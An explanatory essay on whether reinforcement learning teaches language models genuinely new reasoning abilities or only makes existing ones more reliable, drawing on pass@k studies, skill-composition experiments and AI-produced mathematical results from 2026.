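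Reinforcement learning may only make a model better at finding answers it could already reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one set of scientific problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

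If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose there are only two problems, and training makes the model reliable on one but worse at the other.

| | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
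| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern during training in one experiment, where the score for single attempts rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while the score for 256 attempts fell. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the base model's working on 25 school arithmetic problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that a model could solve more problems after training on solutions written by a stronger model.

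The result is good evidence about the training methods Yue and colleagues tested, but it doesn't mean a base model is as capable as a trained one in practice. One correct answer among 255 wrong ones is of little use unless someone can recognise it. Whether a model counts as already having an ability also depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues concede that a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution to any problem.

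### Whether the abilities are new

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.3 to 0.7. If the steps are independent, the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent, to 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The untrained model would still have about a 27 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. With ten steps, its chance over the same number of attempts would be less than 0.1 per cent, compared with about 97 per cent for the trained model. The training has only made the model better at steps it could already do, but the result looks like a new ability.

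They tested this by training models on single operations in invented systems of algebra and then giving them problems with two to five operations. The models' success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the individual steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had practised with, and could combine operations in structures they hadn't seen.

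In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of a model gaining a new ability. They adapted an old computer game about factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for it that could not have been in any model's training data. On one type of puzzle, their starting model solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem. Training with pass-or-fail rewards failed too, because the model never succeeded and so never earned a reward. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and switched to pass-or-fail rewards once the model occasionally succeeded. Its success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent on new puzzles of the same type.

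This refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what it could do in a large number of attempts. The starting model had already had some post-training, so the experiment doesn't compare reinforcement learning directly with a base model. It also depended on partial credit, which is easy to give for a program with many tests but much harder for a mathematical proof. Sun and colleagues found that models trained this way on other programming tasks could combine skills they had learned separately, but remained weak on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. They also cite earlier work on ProRL, a method of training models for longer, which extended what models could do on some puzzles they had started out badly on.

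Studies from 2026 have narrowed the dispute but not settled it. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average score at 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. When they added about twenty solutions from a teacher in each of three rounds of training, the score rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models. The new solutions therefore started with outside help, and reinforcement learning made them reliable.

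Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual token choices that account for the gains from reinforcement learning. On 120 competition problems, reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4 per cent of positions. This raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, about nine-tenths of the full improvement. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, produced about a third of the improvement. Making the base model favour its own most probable answers more strongly produced none.

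So the base model could produce most of the text, but reinforcement learning had taught the other model when to choose differently. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, because changing a few choices may transform the results without teaching the model any new steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. Most of these experiments used small models, so they can't show how much reinforcement learning contributes to the leading commercial systems.

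### The mathematical results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good place to look for abilities beyond the human record, because their solutions can't be copied from a textbook. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. OpenAI used AI to construct a claimed proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Other systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a computer must take to solve certain problems, and a proposed proof of a conjecture about the advantages of quantum computers.

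The evidence for these results varies. The proposed proof about quantum computers is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is very strong evidence that the proof is valid, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. The refutations are only candidates. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs. The others still need to be checked, and TNW reported OpenAI's warning that they could contain errors.

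The number of manuscripts a system produces is weak evidence of how often it succeeds, unless we also know how many problems it tried. Epoch AI measured the success rate of GPT-6 Astra on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a fixed budget, the model solved 2 of 68, about 3 per cent. That would be a low score on an exam, but nobody had solved these problems before.

If even a few of the proofs are correct, a system that started by learning from human text can go beyond what people have written. This would not show that it is better than people at mathematics, since human mathematicians also prove new theorems. It also would not show that predicting text was enough, because OpenAI's account of Astra includes reinforcement learning. Mathematics suits that training unusually well because computers can check many of the answers. A system that can also check its proofs as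 it works can discard failed attempts that a system trained only to imitate could not recognise. To find out how much prediction contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems, number of attempts and means of checking.
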